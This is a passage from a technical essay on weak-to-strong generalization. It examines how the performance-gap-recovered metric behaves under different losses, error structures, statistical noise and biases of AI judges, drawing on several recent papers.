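The choice still matters when the student is nearly perfect. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes simple two-layer networks and finds conditions under which the student's error shrinks as the square of the supervisor's. Ignoring constants, a supervisor with a squared error of 0.01 would then produce a student with a squared error of 0.0001. With a ceiling of zero error, PGR is 0.99 on the squared error and 0.90 on its root. Under other conditions, the student improves less or not at all.

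### From squared error to probabilities

Many models output probabilities, and researchers usually train them with cross-entropy, a loss that is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to this case. They used Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that each come from a convex function ψ:

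D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

This is the gap at x between ψ and its tangent line at y. If ψ(x) = x², it equals (x − y)², the squared error. Another choice of ψ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that doesn't depend on the model. A version of Pythagoras's theorem holds for all divergences defined this way, so the same argument shows that the student's cross-entropy is at most the supervisor's cross-entropy minus the misfit, which is now the KL divergence between their probabilities.

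However, the KL divergence depends on which model comes first. If the student gives an answer a probability of 50 percent and the supervisor gives it 90 percent, the divergence is 0.51 with the student first and 0.37 with the supervisor first. The theorem requires training to minimize the divergence with the student first, but ordinary training minimizes it with the supervisor first.

Standard classifiers also don't form a convex set. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore trained a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the strong model. Averaging adds an error term that shrinks with the square root of k. They used 100 classifiers in their main experiments. On four language datasets, with GPT-2 as the supervisor, larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss.

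The misfit was consistently larger than the gain, though, partly because even a strong model trained on correct labels couldn't reproduce the correct answers exactly. Gain and misfit matched more closely when Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured every loss against the best such model's predictions instead of the correct answers. But this treats that model's mistakes as correct, so a student that avoids one of them gets a worse score.

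A lower cross-entropy also doesn't guarantee more right answers. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 10 percent, the student 40 percent and the ceiling 90 percent. The loss is 2.30 for the supervisor, 0.92 for the student and 0.11 for the ceiling, so the student's PGR on cross-entropy is 0.63. The student still chooses the wrong answer, so its PGR on accuracy is 0. Cross-entropy turns a right-or-wrong task into a graded one, in which an answer can be partly corrected.

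*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the assumptions that the set is convex and contains the correct outputs. It guarantees a gain, averaged over many possible training runs, if the student's outputs match the average output of all the supervisors that could have led to that student. Different supervisors make different random errors, which partly cancel in the average, but averaging cannot remove an error that all the supervisors share. In the paper's experiments, students had a lower loss when they learned from the combined predictions of several supervisors, each trained on different data.

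### Which errors the student can represent

In the essay example, the supervisor scored one essay 2 points too low and the other correctly. We can split this error into two parts. The supervisor scored the essays 1 point too low on average, and it got the difference between them wrong by 2 points. The student can only give both essays the same score, so it inherits the first part of the error and filters out the second.

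Li and Cai show that this split, and not the supervisor's total error, determines how useful a supervisor is. For a student that finds the closest outputs in a linear set, the student's error is the ceiling's error plus the inherited part of the supervisor's error. It follows that

PGR = (filtered error − ceiling's error) / (supervisor's error − ceiling's error)

In their example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two cases, and the ceiling's error is 2.

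| | Inherited | Filtered | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors mostly hard to represent | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Errors mostly easy to represent | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | −0.33 |

Two supervisors can therefore be equally accurate, yet one's student may improve on its supervisor while the other's does worse. In a simulation with several supervisors, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open how often this happens with real models.

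They also prove that researchers can't tell from the models' outputs alone whether a student improved. In one example, the supervisor and student give the same outputs in two situations, so the misfit is 1 in both, and only the correct answers differ. The squared error rises from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and falls from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Charikar and colleagues' guarantee does not apply because the student can't represent the correct answers exactly, so researchers need some correct labels to tell the situations apart.

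How much error the student inherits also depends on how similar the two models are. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of identifying a car's brand from a photo. If the supervisor relies on the car's shape and the student on the logo, the supervisor's mistakes act like random noise in the student's training and average out over many labels. If both rely on the shape, the student copies the mistakes.

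Suppose the supervisor uses a independent features and the student uses b, with an overlap of k, and the student learns from n weak labels. If both sets of features are good enough for the task, so that noise in the supervisor's training labels causes nearly all the error, then approximately

PGR ≥ 1 − k/a − (b/n) × (a − k)/a

Dong and colleagues' simulations used 200 features for the supervisor and 100 for the student. With those numbers and 2,000 weak labels, the bound is 0.90 for an overlap of 10 features and 0.52 for an overlap of 90. More weak labels reduce only the last term, so they can't remove the errors in shared features. When noise was not the main source of error, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

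### Three benchmarks

A student may have several supervisors, as in *MACPO*, and learn from an average of their labels. Li and Cai distinguish three possible achievements for such a student: beating the averaged labels, beating the best single supervisor, and matching the ceiling. None of these implies another. The following cases are invented, but their errors follow Li and Cai's formulas.

| | Averaged labels | Best supervisor | Ceiling | Student | PGR from averaged labels | PGR from best supervisor |
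|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good and one bad supervisor | 13 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.67 | −3.00 |
| Supervisors with opposite errors | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.00 | 0.89 |
| A single, very accurate supervisor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When a good supervisor is averaged with a bad one, the student removes much of the error in the average but is still less accurate than the good supervisor. When the supervisors' errors mostly cancel, the student is more accurate than either supervisor but not than their average. When a single supervisor is more accurate than the ceiling, a student that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1 even though it is less accurate than its supervisor, because both differences in the PGR formula are negative.

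A student trained by a weak supervisor can also do better than the ceiling. Li and Cai describe a student that halves every number it learns. If the correct number is 1 and the supervisor gives 2, the student outputs 1 and has no error, because the halving happens to cancel the supervisor's error. Trained on the correct number, it would output 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. PGR is therefore 1/0.75, or 1.33.

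Dong and colleagues also compare the student with the strong model trained directly on the small set of correct labels that the supervisor learned from. If the directly trained model does better than the student, weak supervision was unnecessary. In their simulations with a large overlap in features, the student beat its supervisor but not the directly trained model.

### What carries over to text

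The theory applies most directly to models that predict scores, such as a judge that grades essays. To apply it to a model that writes summaries, we would need a distance between texts, and the obvious choices don't work.

Distance in wording has the same flaw as edit distance, because a student that rephrases its supervisor's summary but repeats the false claim has a large misfit even though it has corrected nothing.

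A large language model may also be able to reproduce everything its supervisor writes, including the errors, especially if training adjusts all of its weights. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that a student that can represent the supervisor exactly will copy it under perfect training, so the misfit will be 0. Any correction by such a student must come from training that doesn't reach perfect imitation, so the theorem doesn't explain it.

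Another difficulty is that two good answers can be far apart. Suppose the reference answer for the person who asked for a vegetarian dinner is a lasagna made with vegetable stock. The supervisor's lasagna with beef stock differs from it by one word, while the student's chickpea curry differs in almost every line. The student's PGR would be hugely negative, even though its recipe is vegetarian and the supervisor's is not.

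We could instead treat the correct output as a set of probabilities over good answers, which suits the cross-entropy version of the theorem, but cross-entropy rewards variety as well as quality. Suppose the target is a vegetarian curry half the time and a vegetarian lasagna half the time. The supervisor writes each of them 25 percent of the time and a beef dish otherwise. The student writes the curry 99 percent of the time and the lasagna 1 percent. The supervisor's cross-entropy is 1.39, the student's is 2.31 and a perfect match would score 0.69, so PGR is −1.33. But all of the student's recipes are vegetarian, compared with half of the supervisor's, so PGR is 1 when measured by the share of acceptable recipes.

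A rubric avoids these problems, because a curry and a lasagna can both get full marks and a paraphrased error still loses points. We can then treat the distance to a perfect score as the error. But training doesn't select the student whose rubric scores are closest to the supervisor's, so the projection argument no longer applies. A difference in score between the two models could be a gain or a loss.

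The idea most likely to carry over is that students inherit some kinds of error and filter out others. Two supervisors might have the same average rubric score even though one consistently fails to say who a decision affects and the other gets scattered facts wrong. A student should copy the first supervisor's omission but correct many of the second's mistakes. Researchers could test this by comparing PGR across criteria. Li and Cai ran only simulations, and their proofs don't cover ordinary finetuning, in which the model's internal features also change.

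## How noise and mistaken judges distort the figure

The calculations so far have mostly treated the three scores in the PGR formula as exact. But each score depends on which inputs were tested, how the training run happened to go and how the judge graded. PGR can greatly magnify errors from any of these sources.

### A small gap magnifies small errors

In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), for example, Cui, Zhang and colleagues used a graded score to evaluate models on slot filling, which means extracting details such as a restaurant's name from a request to a home assistant. They finetuned five supervisors of roughly a billion parameters each on 2,000 requests, then trained Llama 2 7B on the supervisors' outputs for another 2,000 requests.

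Their measure, SLU-F1, gives partial credit for near matches. It comes from *SLURP* (2020), which also supplied the requests. If the model extracts a value for the right slot, SLU-F1 counts one hit. It then adds the distance between the extracted value and the correct one to both the false positives and the false negatives. It does this once with distance in words and once with distance in characters, and computes a single score from the combined counts:

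F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false positives + false negatives)

In an example from *Timers and Such* (2021), a model should extract "pizzas". If it extracts "pizza", the word distance is 1 because the only word is wrong, and the character distance is 0.17 because one of six characters is missing. This counts as two true positives, 1.17 false positives and 1.17 false negatives, for a score of 0.63. Extracting "fries" scores 0.52 and extracting nothing scores 0, so most of the credit is for finding the right slot. *Timers and Such* also questions whether character distance suits numbers. If someone asks for an 11-minute timer, 91 has one wrong digit and 22 has two, but 91 is usually the worse mistake because it is much further from 11.

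The OPT-1.3B supervisor scored 0.665 and the ceiling 0.748, a gap of 0.083. Cui and colleagues trained the student three times, and its score averaged 0.660 with a standard deviation of 0.059. PGR divides by the gap, which multiplies that standard deviation by 12, to about 0.71. A student one standard deviation above the average would therefore have a PGR of 0.65, and one the same distance below, −0.77. The published figure, calculated from unrounded scores, is −0.066 ± 0.715. This spread comes only from the student, because the supervisor and the ceiling each have a single score.

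The best results came from combining all five supervisors. The student learned to predict a distribution over the supervisors' outputs instead of copying any one of them, and scored 0.721 ± 0.013, a PGR of 0.668 ± 0.166. Preference training, in which the supervisors ranked the student's own outputs, raised the score to 0.724 and the PGR to 0.705 ± 0.187. That PGR is the average of three runs, which gave 0.490, 0.813 and 0.813, and its usual 95 percent confidence interval is 0.24 to 1.17. This is good evidence that the student recovered some of the gap, but weak evidence that it recovered 70 percent. The evidence that preference training helped is stronger than the overlapping spreads suggest, because all three students improved.

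The size of the gap also makes PGRs from different tasks hard to compare. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had weak models predict which of two replies people would prefer, on a different kind of data from their training data. They then trained strong models on these predictions and used GPT-4o to judge the strong models' replies. One strong model learned from a single weak model in the ordinary way. Another used RAVEN, which learns how much weight to give each of three weak models.

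| Win rate, % | Supervisor | Ordinary student | RAVEN student | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary | PGR, RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From helpfulness to harmlessness | 59.8 | 61.4 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| From summaries to human-like chat | 57.5 | 67.9 | 70.4 | 83.0 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

RAVEN raised the win rate by similar amounts on the two tasks, 2.7 and 2.5 points. But it raised PGR by 0.37 on the first and only 0.10 on the second, because PGR divides the gain by the gap, which is 7.2 points on the first task and 25.5 on the second.

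Very different losses can also give nearly the same PGR. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on a weaker model's answers to ethics questions, and it scored 18.5 points below its supervisor. On grade-school math, with a different supervisor, it scored only 2.4 points below. The PGRs are −2.44 and −2.43 because PGR divides each loss by the performance gap, which was 7.5 points for ethics and one point for math.

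### Confidence intervals for a ratio

The usual way to get a confidence interval is to add and subtract about two standard errors. This works badly for a ratio such as PGR if the denominator could be close to zero. Fieller's method instead finds the values of PGR that are compatible with the scores.

If the true PGR is r, the student's true score is a fraction r of the way from the supervisor's to the ceiling's. With measured scores W, S and C for the supervisor, student and ceiling, the difference

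S − (1 − r)W − rC

should then be close to zero. If the errors in the three scores are independent, with standard errors σ_W, σ_S and σ_C, the standard error of this difference is

√(σ_S² + (1 − r)²σ_W² + r²σ_C²)

The 95 percent interval contains every r for which the difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. In the following example, the student always scores exactly halfway between the other two, and each score has a standard error of one point.

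| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 64 | 68 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| 60 | 62 | 64 | 0.50 | −0.33 to 1.33 |
| 60 | 61 | 62 | 0.50 | Any value |

In the last row, the gap is 2 points with a standard error of 1.4, so the true gap could be zero and any PGR value is consistent with the scores. An unbounded interval is therefore correct for these data, even though it looks like a failure of the method.

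Jeon and colleagues tested harmlessness on 1,000 prompts. If each win rate came from 1,000 independent comparisons, the ordinary student's PGR of 0.22 would have an interval from −0.63 to 0.75. The true interval is probably narrower, because prompts that are hard for one model are often hard for the others, and this shared variation partly cancels when we subtract scores.

The bootstrap accounts for shared variation by keeping the three models' scores on each prompt together. We draw 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and calculate PGR from this new sample. We repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. If some samples have a gap near zero, their PGRs will be enormous, positive or negative, and discarding them would hide this instability. Redrawing prompts doesn't measure how much PGR varies between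 training runs, so an experiment with one student still needs more runs.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, faced a similar problem when measuring how reliably AI judges can tell models apart. Reliability is a ratio that depends on how much the tested models really differ, and the bootstrap interval for that quantity was wider than the estimate itself. The smallest difference in score that the judges could reliably detect was known to within about 7 percent, so Anand made that the main result. Researchers who report PGR can similarly give the student's gain in points, with an interval, before dividing by the gap.

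### Averaging over tasks

Guo and Yang also tested a way to remove unreliable labels. They asked the supervisor several versions of each question and trained the student only on the half of the questions where the supervisor's answers varied least. With Mistral 7B supervising Llama 3 8B, the results on two benchmarks were as follows.

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gain | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
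| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.9 | 60.3 | 60.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K (math) | 11.6 | 10.5 | 12.6 | −1.1 | 1.0 | −1.07 |

The two PGRs average −0.14, so the student appears to have done worse than its supervisor. But its average gain is 0.65 points and the average gap is 2 points, and dividing the first by the second gives a PGR of 0.33. As with rubric criteria, this method weights each task by its gap, so MMLU counts three times as much as GSM8K.

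Averaging the PGRs makes sense if we want to know what share of the gap a student recovers on a typical task. But the task with the smallest gap, where PGR is least certain, can determine the average. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the student's average gain over its supervisor by the average gap, or by reporting the median PGR when they have many tasks.

Averaging PGRs and computing one PGR from average accuracies can give different results even when no gap is tiny. On three image classification tasks, Jeon and colleagues report an average PGR of 1.8 percent for ordinary training, while the average accuracies give 3.2 percent. Some of this difference may come from averaging over the ten repeated runs, where the same choice arises.

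A student with several supervisors has a PGR for each, and Cui and colleagues report the average. Their supervisors had similar scores, so the method of averaging hardly matters. The choice of supervisor matters more. The student with an average PGR of 0.668 has a PGR of only 0.60 relative to the best of its five supervisors.

### Values below 0 and above 1

Dong and colleagues note that PGR usually lies between 0 and 1, because students usually score between their supervisor and the ceiling. A value outside this range may be real or noise, and the interval for the corresponding difference in scores helps to tell which. We can check whether the student clearly scored below its supervisor when PGR is negative, or clearly above the ceiling when PGR exceeds 1.

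A PGR above 1 can be correct, because the ceiling is not a strict upper limit. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a student that combined all the knowledge in its supervisor and the ceiling model would have reached a PGR of about 1.41.

These readings depend on the ceiling outscoring the supervisor. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Guo and Yang's supervisor scored 89.4 percent and their ceiling 89.1. The student trained on filtered labels scored 90.0, better than both, but its PGR would be −2. The student trained without filtering scored 86.6, worse than both, and would have a PGR of 9.3. Guo and Yang treat PGR as invalid here and don't report it.

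Replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1 biases the average. Suppose a student is exactly as good as its supervisor, and noise gives it a PGR of −0.4 in one run and 0.4 in another. The average is 0, which is correct, but replacing −0.4 with 0 raises it to 0.2.

### Noise that looks like repair

Repair, which counts only the outputs that improved, has the same bias. Suppose the supervisor and the student write identical summaries, each worth 6 points, and the judge gives each summary 5 or 7 at random. The student scores 2 points higher on a quarter of the articles and 2 points lower on another quarter. Repair and damage are therefore both 0.5, even though the summaries are identical.

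If the judge's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, identical outputs appear to show a repair of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. Testing on more articles makes this figure more precise but does not bring it closer to zero. PGR does not have this problem because the false repair and the false damage cancel in its numerator.

A model's outputs vary in quality, so even a perfect judge would find some repair between two copies of the same model if each wrote its own summaries. Researchers can measure this baseline by having the supervisor answer every question twice and calculating the repair from the first set of answers to the second. Anand similarly checked for false positives by generating extra outputs from 12 of the tested systems under identical settings.

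However, subtracting the baseline from a student's repair would usually remove too much. If every output really improves by one point and σ is 1, the measured repair is 1.20 and the measured damage is 0.20. Noise has added 0.20 to each, less than the 0.56 it adds when nothing improves.

Selecting outputs by their scores also creates a false improvement. In the example with identical summaries, suppose we study only the articles where the supervisor scored 5, to see whether the student fixed its worst work. The student averages 6 on those articles. If the ceiling averages 8, PGR appears to be 1/3, but its true value is 0. The supervisor's low scores were partly bad luck, which we shouldn't expect to repeat when the judge grades the student.

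Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The remedy is to use one set of scores to select the outputs and a new set to measure the change. If the judge grades the selected supervisor summaries again, they also average 6, and the improvement disappears.

AI judges are noisy enough for this distortion to matter. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of replies 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. Some of these reversals occurred because Yagubyan changed the order of the replies between repeats, and the replies were deliberately close in quality. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat replies.

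Random reversals of a judge's verdicts need not change a PGR based on win rates. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling win 50, 70 and 90 percent of their comparisons, and the judge then reverses 13.6 percent of all verdicts at random. The win rates become 50, 64.6 and 79.1 percent, but PGR is still 0.50 because the gaps between them shrink by the same factor. PGR is less certain, though, because the gap between supervisor and ceiling has shrunk from 40 points to 29. In Yagubyan's experiment, the reversals were not spread evenly. Many questions had none, while others were close to a coin flip, so the gaps would shrink by only approximately the same factor.

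### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Repeated grading reduces random noise, but it can't remove a judge's consistent mistakes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI models that score essays, found that each judge's scores were wrong in a direction particular to that judge, so repeated scoring gave a more precise estimate of a wrong score.

Some of these mistakes are harmless for PGR. Suppose the judge's average error is b_W for the supervisor, b_S for the student and b_C for the ceiling. Then

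measured PGR = (S − W + b_S − b_W) / (C − W + b_C − b_W)

where W, S and C are now the correct scores. If the three errors are equal, they cancel. In the following table, the correct scores are 4, 6 and 8.

| Judge's error | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0.50 |
| One point too high for all three | 5 | 7 | 9 | 0.50 |
| One point too high for the student | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0.75 |
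| One point too high for the student and the ceiling | 4 | 7 | 9 | 0.60 |
| One point too high for the supervisor | 5 | 6 | 8 | 0.33 |

A generally lenient judge does not distort the figure as long as the same judge grades all three models, because the leniency cancels. A preference for long replies, which length-controlled win rates try to remove, still distorts the figure if the student writes longer replies than its supervisor.

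Even a uniformly lenient judge can distort PGR near the top of the scale. If the correct scores are 6, 8 and 10, a judge that adds a point gives 7, 9 and 10, because the scale stops at 10. PGR rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

Scores tend to crowd together. Yagubyan's judges gave the two sets of replies averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which leaves little room above them, although both sets were meant to be good. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI ratings of research papers fell mostly at 6 and 7. In its own experiments, comparing papers matched human scores better than rating them one by one, but the advantage disappeared after recalibration. The ratings had ordered the papers about as well as the comparisons had, but had mainly placed them wrongly on the scale. That error would matter little for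 a ranking, but it can seriously distort PGR, which depends on the distances between scores.

### Rubric scores or pairwise comparisons?

Several recent studies compare judges that score one output at a time with judges that pick the better of two. The studies disagree about which kind of judge is more trustworthy, partly because they measure different things.

Anand measured how far judges agree about models. Some judges consistently rate a particular model higher than other judges do, and using more prompts does not remove this preference. With one judge and unlimited prompts, reliability can therefore rise only to

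variance between models / (variance between models + variance from judges' preferences for particular models)

When six current judges scored replies from 0 to 5, this limit was between 0.80 and 0.92 on three public benchmarks. When judges instead compared each model's replies with those of GPT-4o-mini, the limit was 0.986. The pairwise test included only 11 models, but the low end of its confidence interval, 0.934, was above all three of those limits. The limit matters for PGR because a judge's preference for a particular model is an error that does not cancel out.

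In pairwise judging, the order of the replies affects the verdict. In Anand's experiment, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first than when it came second. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling win 30, 40 and 50 percent of comparisons with a reference opponent, averaged over both orders. If their replies always come first and each benefits equally, their win rates rise to 34.3, 44.3 and 54.3 percent, but PGR stays at 0.50.

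The benefit varied between models, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. If the student's benefit is one standard deviation above the average, its win rate is about 48 percent and PGR rises to 0.68. Judging every pair in both orders removes this error but doubles the number of judgments.

Anand estimated that even when one judge compares each pair of outputs in both orders on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, a difference in win rate has to be about 10 points to be detected reliably. The whole gap between supervisor and ceiling in Jeon and colleagues' harmlessness experiment was 7.2 points. They used a different judge and different prompts, so Anand's threshold may not apply exactly.

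Comparisons also did better in a study of legal work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by instructions about things like the depth of analysis. Fifty-one lawyers then either graded the results with expert-written rubrics or compared them in pairs. The rankings from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the rubrics, and a comparison took less than half as long as grading with a rubric. The eight AI judges in the study also did better with comparisons.

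However, the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker document in 300 pairs to make it the longer one, then asked lawyers to compare the pairs again. They estimate that about 66 percent of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length. As with chat replies, it is unclear how much of this is bias and how much is credit for more thorough work.

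Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* whether irrelevant features sway a judge. They took pairs of replies and rewrote the one the judge had liked less to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed the preference in about 35 percent of cases when the judge compared the replies, but in only 9 percent when it scored them separately. They also gave judges pairs that followed formatting instructions equally well. Judges scoring the replies separately gave equal scores for 85 to 93 percent of these pairs, while judges comparing them declared a tie for only 2 to 7 percent.

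These results are compatible with Anand's. Putting two outputs side by side makes small differences visible, and judges can agree about those differences even when they are irrelevant. If every judge prefers confident writing, they will often agree and make the same error.

The setup of a comparison may matter more than the choice between comparing outputs and scoring them separately. In *CriterAlign* (2026), scoring two programs separately against a list of criteria matched people's preferences only about half the time. Comparing the programs on each criterion, with further refinements, matched them 66.3 percent of the time. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a study in which a judge that used a rubric to compare answers did as well as one that graded each answer separately.

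Rubric judges also show order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that they favor scores at certain positions in the list of options. For most of the models tested, shuffling the list a few times reduced the resulting error.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

AI judges are known to favor their own outputs, as *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Using a different model as the judge does not fully solve this, because judges also favor models that make mistakes similar to their own.

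*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested how well nine judges could tell whether answers from 39 models were correct without seeing the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 percent. If Qwen2.5-7B were the supervisor and Llama-3.1-70B the student, the student's PGR would be negative under this judge's grades, even though the student was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions.

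All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, which is less likely to be a coincidence than the same result in one pair of models. After controlling for a model's accuracy, the correlation between its similarity to the judge and its score was between 0.35 and 0.65. This does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores, but it is a good reason to avoid a judge that closely resembles one of the models under test.

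A judge that shares the supervisor's mistakes can also hide corrections. Suppose a judge checks 100 factual claims from memory. The supervisor gets 60 right, and the ceiling gets all 100 right. The judge marks 10 of the supervisor's 40 false claims correct and the true versions of those claims wrong. Student A corrects those 10 claims and 10 others. Student B corrects 20 of the other 30 and repeats the 10 false claims that the judge marks correct.

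| | Supervisor | Student A | Student B | Ceiling | PGR, A | PGR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims actually correct | 60 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Claims marked correct | 70 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 1.00 |

The two students are equally accurate, but student A seems to have recovered nothing and student B seems to have recovered everything. If researchers used such a judge to choose between training methods, they would pick the one that leaves the shared mistakes in place. Giving the judge a reliable source, such as the article being summarized, removes this problem when the source settles the question.

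Similarity between the supervisor and the student also affects the result, but it changes the real improvement rather than the measurement. In the same study, strong models gained less from training when their mistakes already resembled the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. A judge from the same model family as both could therefore misjudge the mistakes that the student was least likely to correct.

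Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed roughly twice as much as judges from the same family, so five judges from one company amount to fewer than five independent judges. Using more capable judges may not solve this. Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.
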